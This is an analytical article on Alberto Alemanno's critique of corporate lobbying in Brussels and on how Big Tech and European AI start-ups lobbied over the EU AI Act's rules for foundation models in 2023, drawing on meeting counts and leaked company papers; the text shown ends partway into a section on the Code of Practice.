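# Alberto Alemanno on Big Tech lobbying during the EU AI Act negotiations

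## Who is Alberto Alemanno, and what was being negotiated in 2023?

Alberto Alemanno is an Italian legal scholar who holds the Jean Monnet chair in European Union law at HEC Paris, a French business school. He also founded The Good Lobby, a non-profit that works for more equal access to policymaking. Much of his public work rests on the view that companies have an advantage in Brussels because they reach the people who write EU law more often, earlier and at a higher level than civil society does, meaning consumer, digital rights and anti-corruption groups.

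The negotiations over the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, are a good test of that view. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. During 2023 the negotiators had to decide what to require of companies that build foundation models, large AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that other firms can use to build many applications. The companies developing these models had a lot at stake, and they lobbied over the decision.

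### A scholar of lobbying who also lobbies

Alemanno clerked at the Court of Justice of the EU from 2005 to 2009 and has held the chair since 2011, according to HEC Paris' profile *Alberto Alemanno*. He became known for his work on risk regulation, the study of how public authorities decide which hazards to restrict and how strictly when the science is uncertain. He wrote about food, alcohol and tobacco, and founded the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. He has also written extensively on how citizens take part in EU decisions and on ethics rules for EU officials. HEC Paris lists no study of artificial intelligence among his publications, so any authority he has on the AI Act comes from his knowledge of the institutions and the lobbying around them.

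His book *Lobbying for Change: Find Your Voice to Create a Better Society* (2017) is a guide for ordinary people who want to influence policy. Alemanno regards lobbying as a legitimate activity that too few people know how to do, and The Good Lobby grew out of the same idea. He set it up with volunteers in 2015, and it later became a social enterprise with offices in Brussels, Milan, Paris and Madrid, according to its page *Alberto Alemanno*. It trains citizens with a ten-step guide to lobbying. It also matches non-profits with lawyers, academics and other experts, who work unpaid on about 60 projects a year, according to Ashoka's *Alberto Alemanno*. Ashoka, a network that backs social entrepreneurs, made him a fellow in 2019, so its account is a supporter's.

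The Good Lobby is also a lobby in the ordinary sense, and has been listed in the EU's register of lobbyists since 11 May 2017, according to the database LobbyFacts. In December 2025 The Good Lobby (2025) joined nine other organisations in an ethics complaint against the Swedish MEP Jörgen Warborn. They alleged a conflict of interest because Warborn was leading the Parliament's work on loosening corporate sustainability rules while presiding over SME Europe, a registered lobby group that wanted them loosened.

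An older case best shows how Alemanno works. In July 2016, José Manuel Barroso, President of the Commission from 2004 to 2014, took a senior post at the investment bank Goldman Sachs International. The Commission's code of conduct required former commissioners to notify it of new jobs for 18 months after leaving office, a period that had ended a few weeks earlier. An ethics committee relied on Barroso's written statement that he would not lobby for the bank and concluded that there were insufficient grounds to find a breach of duty.

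Alemanno challenged this in a post for a London School of Economics blog, *How to nudge Barroso out of the revolving door*, written with a colleague, Bodson. The "revolving door" is the movement of people between public office and jobs lobbying that office. He then wrote a legal analysis with two other law scholars, Paskalev and Pech. Their *Memorandum on the ethical and legal issues* argued that the committee had confused two duties. The code's lobbying ban expires after 18 months, but the duty of integrity and discretion in Article 245 of the EU's founding treaty does not, so the end of the ban could not settle whether Barroso had broken that duty. They added that Goldman Sachs stood to gain from Barroso's inside knowledge and connections even if he never approached a former colleague.

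Alemanno also took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman received three complaints, from a group of current and former EU staff, from "two law professors" not named in the published decision, and from a civil society group. In July 2018 the European Ombudsman (2018) confirmed a finding of maladministration, because the Commission should have taken a formal, reasoned decision on the job but had not. The Ombudsman agreed that the treaty duty has no time limit, but made no finding on the memorandum's further argument that Barroso broke EU law. The Commission rejected the criticism, but it had already lengthened the notification period to two years, and to three for former presidents.

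Alemanno both studies lobbying and campaigns to change its rules, often at the same time. The blog post on Barroso introduces him as a professor and as co-founder of The Good Lobby in the same line. He has learned things about Brussels from practice that few academics know. But he tends to describe how EU law gets made while promoting a reform, which is a good reason to check his descriptions against the record.

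### How an EU law is made, and where lobbyists come in

Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. One of its departments writes the draft, usually after a public consultation and a study of the likely costs and benefits. Lobbyists answer the consultation, sit on expert groups and ask for meetings with officials, commissioners and the commissioners' personal staff. This is a good time for a company to try to keep something out of a law, because no one has yet defended the text in public.

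The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which work on it separately. In the Parliament, a committee of members (MEPs) works out the details. A lead negotiator, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's changes and negotiates with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. MEPs can also propose their own amendments, and lobbyists often suggest the wording. The full Parliament then votes on a position.

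The Council represents the 27 national governments. Civil servants go through the text in working groups, ambassadors settle most of what remains, and ministers approve the result. A company can therefore lobby officials in Brussels or a ministry in Paris or Berlin, where it can present its own interest as the country's industrial interest.

A few large countries have a lot of influence at this stage. A law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35 per cent. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they need only one more country to block a law. According to Genna's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024), some dissatisfied governments discussed reopening the AI Act deal.

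The last stage is the trilogue, a closed negotiation in which small teams from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a common text. Outsiders depend on leaks and personal contacts to learn what is being negotiated. The agreed text then goes back to the Parliament and the Council for a final vote.

### General-purpose models, from the 2021 proposal to the 2023 deal

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. Models without a fixed purpose fit badly into this scheme, and the proposal had no specific rules for them. The Council's position of December 2022 put off the main decision by leaving the Commission to work out how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems.

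OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). MEPs now had to decide whether the law should cover only finished products or the whole production chain. Those who favoured covering only products could argue that harm depends on use. Their opponents saw the model as what Genna, a lawyer in Rome and Brussels, calls "a kind of wholesale component". A flaw in the model may carry over to every application built on it, and the firms that build those applications may be unable to find or fix it.

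The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 covered the whole AI supply chain. It put duties on the provider of every foundation model, whatever its size and even if it was given away under an open licence.

The trilogues that autumn got stuck on this point. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", a phrase reported by Reuters and carried by Fortune in *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). Developers would have to follow a code, but the industry would write it, and the paper proposed no penalties at first. Some governments, especially France, feared that stricter rules would hold back European developers. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, replied that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements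 brokered by visionary leaders". He said this a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive.

The final session began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December 2023 with a political agreement. National ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, and the Parliament did so on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The rules for these models, which the final text calls general-purpose AI models, have applied since 2 August 2025.

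The negotiators had split the models into two tiers. All providers have some transparency duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" also have safety duties.

| | Parliament's position, June 2023: every foundation model | Final Act: every general-purpose model | Final Act: extra duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks | No general duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents |
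| Testing and security | Test performance, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved | No general duty | Evaluate the model, including by simulated attack; protect it against intrusion |
| Documentation | Give technical documents and instructions to firms that build on the model | Much the same, and documents for regulators on request | More detailed documents |
| Training data | Control the quality of data; for generative models, summarise the copyrighted material | Summarise all training content; adopt a copyright policy | No further duty |
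| Registration | Enter the model in an EU database | None | Notify the Commission, which publishes a list |
| Open licence | No exemption | Exempt from the documentation duties | No exemption |

The line between the tiers depends partly on how much computation it takes to train a model. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers). A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply six by the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, which is below the line, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, which is above it.

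The threshold only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier, and the Commission can place a smaller model there on other grounds, such as the number of business users. Genna thinks this gives the Commission enough discretion to run its own industrial policy. Gstrein and colleagues find the number too precise and the other criteria too vague.

The Parliament gave up a good deal for most models, since the duties to test for risk and reduce it now bind only the upper tier. Gstrein and colleagues describe the final requirements as "somewhat relaxed". The copyright duties, however, grew. The three governments did not get their way either, since the duties are binding and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Part of their idea survived in the "codes of practice",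 which providers can use to show that they comply, though the Commission's new AI Office oversees the drafting. Whether lobbyists weakened the Act therefore depends on which earlier text it is compared with. The rules for these models are stricter than those in the 2021 proposal.

### What lobbyists and officials had to disclose in 2023

Two kinds of public record existed, one that lobbyists filled in and one that officials and politicians did.

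Lobbyists used the Transparency Register, a database that the Parliament, the Council and the Commission have run jointly under a 2021 agreement. Each organisation reports roughly how much it spends each year on influencing the EU, how many people do the work, and which laws interest it. Consultancies also name their clients. Registration is not legally required, but an organisation could not get a meeting with a commissioner or a long-term pass to the Parliament without it.

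In 2023, commissioners, their personal staff and the directors-general who head the Commission's departments had to publish the date, organisation and subject of their meetings with lobbyists online within two weeks. This rule did not cover lower-ranking officials.

The Barroso affair shows how short these entries can be. In October 2017 a Commission vice-president met Barroso alone in a Brussels hotel. The public list recorded a meeting with "The Goldman Sachs Group" on "trade and defence policy", and no other document about it existed, according to the European Ombudsman's March recommendation (2018). The list omitted Barroso's name because the Commission published only the names of organisations.

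The Parliament's rules on disclosing lobbying meetings changed during the AI Act negotiations. Until 1 November 2023, only rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their meetings with lobbyists on the laws they were handling. After that, the duty covered all MEPs. The narrower rule applied while the Parliament was preparing its June position, and the wider one during the last weeks of the trilogue.

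EU lobbying rules covered the Council least. They applied to the most senior officials of its secretariat, but no EU rule required national ministers or their civil servants to publish whom they met. Each country decided that for itself. In 2023, France and Germany had their own lobby registers, and Italy had no general lobbying law.

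## What does Alemanno say about corporate influence on EU digital law?

Alemanno seems to have said little in public about the AI Act lobbying while it was happening. No column, interview or talk by him on the subject from 2023 has turned up in English, French or Italian. He has written about unequal access to EU lawmaking for years, and since 2025 he has extended that work to technology companies and the Commission's plans to loosen EU rules.

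### The nearest statement from 2023

While the AI Act was in trilogue, Alemanno gave an interview about the Commission's public consultations, in which anyone can comment online on a planned law. The Parliament Magazine published it on 5 September 2023 in *Is the EU’s consultation process broken?* (Thompson, 2023). He said the Commission is content that everybody can take part on paper, "but it's not happening". Industry associations, he said, submit 75 to 80 per cent of the comments. Their comments tend to be technical, full of data and of high quality, so officials favour them "because they're much more useful". He said ordinary citizens cannot write in the language the process expects. In his view, special interests therefore have a disproportionate influence on what policymakers decide.

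Thompson gives no source for the percentage, and it cannot be true of every consultation. A campaign by civil society groups brought in replies from 120,000 citizens to a consultation on companies' duties in their supply chains. The Commission received 1,215 replies when it consulted on its plans for AI in 2020. By its count, 352 (29 per cent) came from companies and business associations, and 406 from individuals.

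However, Alemanno's point about usefulness does not depend on these counts. Citizens sent far more replies to the supply-chain consultation than anyone else, but the Commission left their main messages out of its factual summary. The European Ombudsman agreed with the campaigners that the Commission should have included them.

Alemanno returned to the theme in an October 2023 lecture at the College of Europe in Bruges. In his slides for *EU Participatory Democracy* (2023), he says that citizens can shape their own future, but that doing so takes capabilities, resources and work that "we lack or don't put to use".

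### Why an open consultation favours companies

Sending a comment to the Commission is free, but to write a good one, someone has to know that the consultation exists, read a long legal draft, work out what it would change and reply in terms an official can use. Large companies have paid staff for this, while most citizens never hear of the consultation. Christopher Patz of the European Coalition for Corporate Justice, one of the groups behind the supply-chain campaign, told Thompson that such groups spend a great deal of time and money telling people about consultations.

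How much each party stands to gain or lose also affects who lobbies. Suppose a rule would cost each of ten companies 10 million euros and save each of 100 million people two euros. The public would gain 200 million euros, twice what the companies would lose. Each company would still have good reason to pay a lobbyist 200,000 euros to fight the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon on a legal draft to save two euros. Officials would hear mostly from the companies, even though nobody had shut the public out.

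In *Levelling the EU participatory playing field* (2020), published in the *European Law Journal*, Alemanno treated this inequality as a legal problem. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult citizens and representative associations, and it holds more than 100 public consultations a year, according to the European Court of Auditors. But the Commission decides whom to consult, how and when, and nobody has a corresponding right to take part. Alemanno argued that the Commission had changed its methods without ever making consultations equally accessible to everyone affected. He saw this as conflicting with Article 9 of the Treaty on European Union, which entitles citizens to "equal attention" from the EU's institutions.

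On a formal reading of Article 9, citizens get equal attention if anyone may comment and officials treat all comments alike. A Commission spokesperson told Thompson roughly this, saying that officials value contributions for their relevance and give no extra weight to any type of contributor. Alemanno instead proposes a substantive reading, under which the institutions would have to make sure that people have an equal opportunity to reach policymakers in practice. That also depends on how well informed people are and whether anyone listens. Equal opportunity would still let officials find some arguments better than others.

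His reading is a proposal that the Commission does not follow in practice. It would also be hard to judge when the institutions had done enough, since people differ in money, time and skill, and no consultation can remove all those differences. Other experts are more content with the present system. Adriana Bunea, a political scientist at the University of Bergen who studies consultations, told Thompson that citizens' preferences have "a fair chance" of making it into Commission policy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considers the EU's approach among the best in the world. The OECD's view does not contradict Alemanno's, because a system can be better than most governments' and still favour companies.

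### More lobbyists rather than fewer

To counter corporate influence, Alemanno wants more people to lobby, and he wrote *Lobbying for Change* to show them how.

Alemanno defines citizen lobbying as "lobbying by citizens for citizens", according to Belo (2025) in *De que forma é que o lobby influencia a regulamentação tecnológica*, a Portuguese master's thesis on technology lobbying in the EU. Citizen lobbyists follow a law as it takes shape, pick out the issues that matter and plan how to influence the people deciding them. Alemanno distinguishes this from activism by its methods, targets and aims. For example, signing a petition to lawmakers is citizen lobbying, while blocking a road to protest against climate change is activism. His book *Lobbying for Change* includes an example from digital policy, a successful challenge to Facebook's use of private data, according to The Good Lobby's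 page on the book.

Alemanno argued in *To Build Europe We Need Citizen Lobbyists* (2017) that citizen lobbying complements representative democracy because it lets people act on their distrust of the EU between elections. A ban on lobbying would prevent this too, since campaigners ask for meetings and suggest amendments just as companies do.

Even with citizen lobbying, the person who stands to save two euros has no reason to read the draft, and a campaign group that reads it for them needs money. Alemanno's later work focuses more on changing the institutions. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), he wrote that the EU appears to have plenty of tools for participation but has always been suspicious of popular sovereignty. By 2020 he was calling for "structural, power-shifting reforms". He then wrote *Towards a permanent citizens' participatory mechanism in the EU* (2022) for the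 European Parliament, proposing a standing body of randomly selected citizens to advise on policy. In *Beyond EU Law Heroes* (2025), he treated strategic litigation, the use of court cases to change policy, as another form of democratic participation.

### Do lawmakers need what the companies know?

Companies often know things that lawmakers need to know. In 2023 only a few developers knew first-hand how to train the largest models, what it cost to test them and which safeguards worked. Officials who refused to speak to them would probably have written a worse law. Companies also have a right to be heard, because the Commission must consult the "parties concerned", which clearly include a developer facing large fines. Bunea made a similar point to Thompson about consultations in general, that citizens are a fundamental type of stakeholder but only one of several legitimate types.

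No reply from Alemanno about AI in particular has turned up. In general, he concedes much of the objection, because he accepts that companies may lobby and that officials find their submissions more useful. He objects that producing useful submissions takes money. A consumer group without engineers cannot supply the same data, so officials can come to depend on one side's evidence even if everyone behaves properly. He wants to strengthen the other side, as The Good Lobby tries to do by matching non-profits with unpaid experts. He also argued in 2017 that citizens have expertise of their own.

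In the 2023 interview, Alemanno also discussed the panels of 150 randomly selected citizens that the Commission had begun to hold on some planned laws. He pointed out that the Parliament and the Council, which usually face studies that contradict each other, could now also consider what the panel thought.

This answer works for some of the questions the AI Act raised. Small businesses and citizens have as much right as OpenAI to an opinion on whether developers or the firms that build on their models should pay for safety tests, because that is partly a question of fairness. But a citizens' panel cannot answer the technical question of whether a particular test can detect a dangerous capability. Independent researchers can help, though they often need the developer's permission to examine a model closely, and so would unpaid experts.

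### Musk and the "Brussels defect"

Alemanno's work on consultations is about who gets heard while the EU is making a law. In 2025 he turned to companies that may be powerful enough to stop the EU from enforcing its existing laws. He and Jacquelyn Veraldi, a research fellow at the Central European University's Democracy Institute, edited a collection of essays and wrote its opening and closing chapters.

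*Musk, Power, and the EU* (Alemanno and Veraldi, 2025) starts from Elon Musk's position in early 2025. Musk had helped fund Donald Trump's presidential campaign and received a role in the new administration. He also controlled the social network X, the AI company xAI, and SpaceX, whose rockets launch European satellites and whose Starlink service Ukraine relies on in its war with Russia. In January 2025 he interviewed the leader of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland on X, shortly before a German election. About 150 Commission officials watched for breaches of EU rules, but the Commission took no action afterwards.

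The two authors attribute this to fear that the United States would retaliate with tariffs or withdraw its military protection. They call the result the "Brussels defect", a play on "Brussels effect", the term for the EU's ability to set rules that the rest of the world follows. They argue that the EU is now failing to apply those rules to foreign companies on its own territory, and they see a threat of plutocracy, in which the rich hold political power and shape policy to suit themselves.

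Alemanno and Veraldi accept that business lobbying is legitimate if governments regulate and monitor it properly. But they find it impossible to tell where legitimate lobbying ends when a businessman is part of a foreign government. This problem is different from unequal access to consultations, and they do not think the Transparency Register can deal with it. The register records budgets and staff, which reveal little if a government makes threats on a company's behalf.

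They consider several other legal responses and have doubts about all of them:

- **The Digital Services Act**, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, dates from before this alliance of companies and government. It could still help, but only if EU leaders had the courage to enforce it.
- **Competition law** can limit a company's power in a market. The authors question whether it can also deal with the political power that comes from owning platforms and data.
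- **Sanctions** can freeze a person's assets and bar them from the EU, and the EU already uses them against people who undermine democracy on Russia's behalf. All 27 governments would have to agree.
- **The Anti-Coercion Instrument**, a regulation of 2023, lets the EU answer economic pressure from another country with restrictions on trade, public contracts and intellectual property. It needs a qualified majority of governments, which the authors think would be hard to find, and its text does not mention democracy.

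The chapter's most direct comment on Big Tech lobbying concerns the last of these. Alemanno and Veraldi suggest that the instrument might cover Meta's lobbying of the US government to press the EU into revising its rules for platforms. Yet they report growing agreement that the EU could not use it against tariffs that depend on changes in EU policy. That is hard to reconcile with Article 2 of the regulation, under which coercion exists when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU change a policy. A tariff of that kind seems a clear case. It would be harder to show that the US government had applied such pressure, since lobbying by Meta would not be enough.

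The authors also put some hope in civil society. They mention the former Facebook employee who leaked internal research on the harm the company's platforms caused, and the Schrems court cases, which forced companies to reconsider how they transfer Europeans' data abroad. But they add that campaign groups are losing funding, and that public anger over the Qatargate corruption scandal in the European Parliament led to no major reform.

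The "Brussels defect" is an overstatement, because the EU has applied its rules to large platforms. In April 2025, a month before the book appeared, the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. In December it fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act. These fines are small for such companies, and fear of retaliation may have kept them low.

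### Deregulation and the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act. The Good Lobby (2025) replied in December that the package would weaken the protection of personal data and let big technology companies use more of it. In the same post, it mentioned that Alemanno had contributed to a collection of expert comments on "simplification", the Commission's name for this policy, but it did not attribute the criticism of the package to him.

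Alemanno's own criticism is mostly about procedure. In February 2026, more than 50 professors of European law objected to the Commission's plans for "Better Regulation", its rules for consulting the public and assessing the effects of new laws. They feared the Commission would routinely use the shortcuts it had taken with the 2025 omnibus packages. In The Good Lobby's *Academics warn of back door move to institutionalise deregulation* (2026), Alemanno accused the Commission of using geopolitical threats to dismantle protections while "side-stepping public consultation and ignoring evidence".

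Alemanno was now defending consultations after years of criticising them for favouring companies. The two positions are compatible, because even a consultation that companies dominate gives civil society a draft to read and a deadline for replying. Without a consultation, influence depends more on personal contacts, and Alemanno says companies have more of those.

Independent findings support the complaint about procedure. According to The Good Lobby, the European Ombudsman found in November 2025 that the Commission had committed maladministration by preparing an earlier omnibus, on sustainability rules, without an impact assessment or a consultation. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* also criticises the lack of a comprehensive impact assessment for the digital package. The centre, a Berlin think tank, warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies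 in markets they already dominate. Neither finding shows that lobbying by those companies produced the package.

Alemanno also disputes the economic case for deregulation. After industry representatives pressed national leaders to deregulate at a meeting in Antwerp, his organisation, The Good Lobby, published *5 myths about EU regulation debunked* (2026). The piece is unsigned but credits Alemanno with the argument that such myths damage public trust and democratic accountability.

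| Claim about the EU | Reply |
|---|---|
| Its economy is falling hopelessly behind that of the United States | Several EU countries match or exceed US output per hour; Europeans work fewer hours |
| Its rules only impose costs | Europeans live longer than Americans, and incomes are more equal |
| Its rules stifle growth | One set of rules replaces 27, and the single market has raised GDP per person by 12 to 22 per cent since 1993 |
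| Its rules are not fit for purpose | The Commission enforces them too weakly |
| Its rules explain its weak economy | National governments maintain many of the most harmful barriers |

Some of these replies are weak. Life expectancy depends on many things besides regulation, such as diet and health care. The countries named for their high productivity include Ireland and Luxembourg, where the profits of foreign companies inflate the figures. The point about the single market is stronger and applies to technology companies, which would otherwise have to follow different rules in each country. It is a good argument for one AI law instead of 27, but it does not settle how strict that law should be.

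## Does the evidence show that companies had more access, and that it changed the law?

Companies had many more meetings about the AI Act than civil society groups. It is harder to show that those meetings changed the text, since a lawmaker who sided with a company might have done so without meeting it. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns to reduce corporate influence on EU law. The group is not neutral, but it has published its main counts for 2023 and quoted at length from the companies' own papers.

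### Who met lawmakers in 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, counted MEPs' meetings whose records mentioned AI, using data that the database Parltrack had collected on 12 October. It sorted the visitors by type from public information. Companies and trade associations had 185 of the 277 meetings it found for 2023, or 67 per cent, up from 56 per cent in 2019–22. Civil society's share fell from 13 to about 10 per cent.

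Most of these meetings took place before the Parliament voted on its position in June. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings. That month, the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings in March, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

The imbalance was larger among senior Commission officials. Of their 97 meetings on AI, 84 (87 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their personal staff.

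In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share of senior Commission officials' meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent, lower than the earlier figure of 87 per cent. The earlier figure covers only part of the year, while the later one appears to cover all of it. Twenty more meetings by the end of December, seven of them with companies, would be enough to explain the drop. But that would have been a sharp change from the previous months, so the group may also have sorted the visitors differently. The earlier figure is easier to check because the group gave no counts for the later one.

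AI may not have been unusual in this respect. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis, published in October 2026, of lobbying meetings since the European election of June 2024. Companies and trade associations had just over 63 per cent of the meetings with registered groups. The periods and institutions differ, but the corporate share of MEPs' meetings on AI in 2023 seems to have been only slightly higher than in EU lobbying in general. The corporate share of the Commission's meetings on AI was much higher.

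The newspaper counted 302 meetings for Google, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, more than for any European company. Two large environmental non-profits, WWF and Transport & Environment, had even more, with 431 and 410, but they still struggled to stop changes to EU climate policy.

American companies also averaged more Commission meetings than European ones from 2025 to September 2026, with 5.5 per registered company against 2.4. Kitson (2026) reports these figures in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, citing an analysis by the Dutch outlet Emerce. A few very large companies account for much of the gap. Without American groups that have a European registered address, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, the ratio of American to European meetings per company falls from more than two to 1.6.

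### Lobbying budgets, and what the records miss

The technology industry declared lobbying budgets of 97 million euros in 2021, 113 million in 2023 and 151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Between 2021 and 2023, EU consumer prices rose about as much as the budgets, so real spending hardly changed while the AI Act was being negotiated. Budgets then rose 34 per cent by 2025, far more than inflation. The number of full-time technology lobbyists grew from 699 to 890 between 2023 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

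These figures cover lobbying on every digital law, and the companies supply them. Nobody knows how much they spent on the AI Act.

The meeting records have larger gaps. The Financial Times found errors and missing entries, and calls its counts estimates. It also found that MEPs had held about 29,000 meetings with organisations not in the Transparency Register. In 2023 most MEPs did not yet have to publish their meetings, so the true number of meetings on AI was probably well above 277. The members who published voluntarily may not have been typical. A count also gives a short call with an assistant the same weight as an hour with a commissioner. None of these figures include companies' meetings with national ministers, which turned out to matter a great deal.

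### What the companies asked for, and what they got

One way to look for influence is to compare what a company asked for with the law that followed. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the draft Act. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom of information request, and Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, compared it with the position the Parliament adopted in June 2023.

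OpenAI mainly worried that the Act would class all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that people could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work, and argued that labelling rules were enough. It also wanted exceptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description, and wanted to be able to make safety updates without a long official assessment first.

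The Parliament's text met the first three requests. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then.

Google, Microsoft and Meta sent papers to national governments during the trilogue, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them from the Swedish government. Meta's 134-page paper copied the negotiators' table, which showed the three institutions' texts side by side, and filled the last column with Meta's own wording and reasons. This is the kind of useful and expensive submission that Alemanno says gives companies an advantage. Yet the companies lost on several points in the final Act.

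| Request | Company | Did the final Act grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI, 2022 | Yes, but the models have duties of their own |
| Label realistic AI-generated content instead of classing its source as high-risk | OpenAI, 2022 | Yes |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education | OpenAI, 2022 | Largely, for narrow or preparatory tasks |
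| Drop the reference to independent experts in testing | Microsoft, 2023 | Largely; developers may do the testing themselves |
| Regulate only the most capable models | Microsoft, 2023 | Partly; safety duties are limited to them, transparency duties are not |
| Reject a special tier for advanced models | Google, 2023 | No |
| Drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | No; developers must summarise all training content |
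| Do not require chatbots to tell users that they are AI | Google and Microsoft, 2023 | No |

OpenAI did best, and it made its requests before the Parliament had settled on a text, which fits Alemanno's view that early access matters. But six months after the white paper, the Parliament's lead negotiators still proposed to class ChatGPT and similar systems as high-risk, so the paper had not persuaded them at first. They dropped the idea after a month of heavy lobbying and an objection from Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, that it would cover many harmless activities. Microsoft and Google had made the same argument as OpenAI, so no one can isolate the effect of a single paper.

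Corporate Europe Observatory also thinks Microsoft had inside information about the trilogue. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked negotiators to focus on "the most capable category of models", four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering tiers. The timing is suspicious, but in early September Google had already suggested covering "only the most capable foundation models", so Microsoft could have reached the same position without a leak.

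### Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Berlin

The biggest threat to the rules for foundation models came from the French, German and Italian governments, which opposed binding duties in November 2023. Two European start-ups had lobbied for much the same position.

Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, started in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, it met the head of the Commission's digital department, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Mistral and another French AI company, Dust, also dined with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had made a suggestion and seen the head of state announce something based on it a week later. This is striking evidence of access, but the remark as quoted does not mention the AI Act.

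Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founding adviser to the company and France's former secretary of state for digital affairs. While in office in 2022, O called for a separate European framework for AI and said "we need more regulation". In 2023 he argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter against the rules that 150 companies signed. He also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta.

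France's ethics authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory says his shares in Mistral reportedly earned him 23 million euros, and that French senators criticised his conflict of interest. It does not report any official finding that he broke the authority's restrictions. The case resembles Barroso's move to Goldman Sachs.

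The German AI developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers, state secretaries and Chancellor Olaf Scholz between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a government retreat in August. In papers that the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, the company asked the government to regulate applications of AI but not the models. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, took a similar position in October after French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives.

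The order of events is consistent with successful lobbying. But both governments also had their own reasons to protect these companies, since a domestic AI industry would be popular. France wanted a competitor to OpenAI, and its best hope was Mistral, which had raised 105 million euros within four weeks of its founding. In April 2023, before the 12 meetings, an internal memo at Habeck's ministry had already recommended that the ministry become more visible in AI because of the media coverage.

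But industrial policy and lobbying are hard to separate here. A ministry that wants to help its AI industry has to find out which rules would hurt it, and will usually ask the companies. France and Germany heard from start-ups with a direct interest in lighter rules, and had fewer sources for the opposite view. The lobbying probably made both governments more determined and gave them their arguments, even if they would have worried about the Act without it.

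The companies also had a serious argument that a minister could accept on its merits. Mensch held that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying model. A model that drafts birthday messages can also screen job applicants, and only the second use puts anyone's career at risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal, written before Mistral existed, had taken the same approach. However, the argument does not address flaws in the model itself, and it suits the developers, since their customers would bear most of the cost of complying.

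The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, but Mensch called it "perfectly manageable". Corporate Europe Observatory considers the outcome a victory for the companies, and noted in 2024 that only GPT-4 crossed the computing threshold for the stricter duties. This advantage was temporary, because more models cross a fixed threshold as developers use more computing power.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested 15 million euros. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory reports this suspicion but offers no proof. The deal weakened Mistral's argument that lighter rules would make Europe less dependent on American companies.

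### The Code of Practice

The Act left many details to the Code of Practice. According to Euronews (2025), thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code from September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

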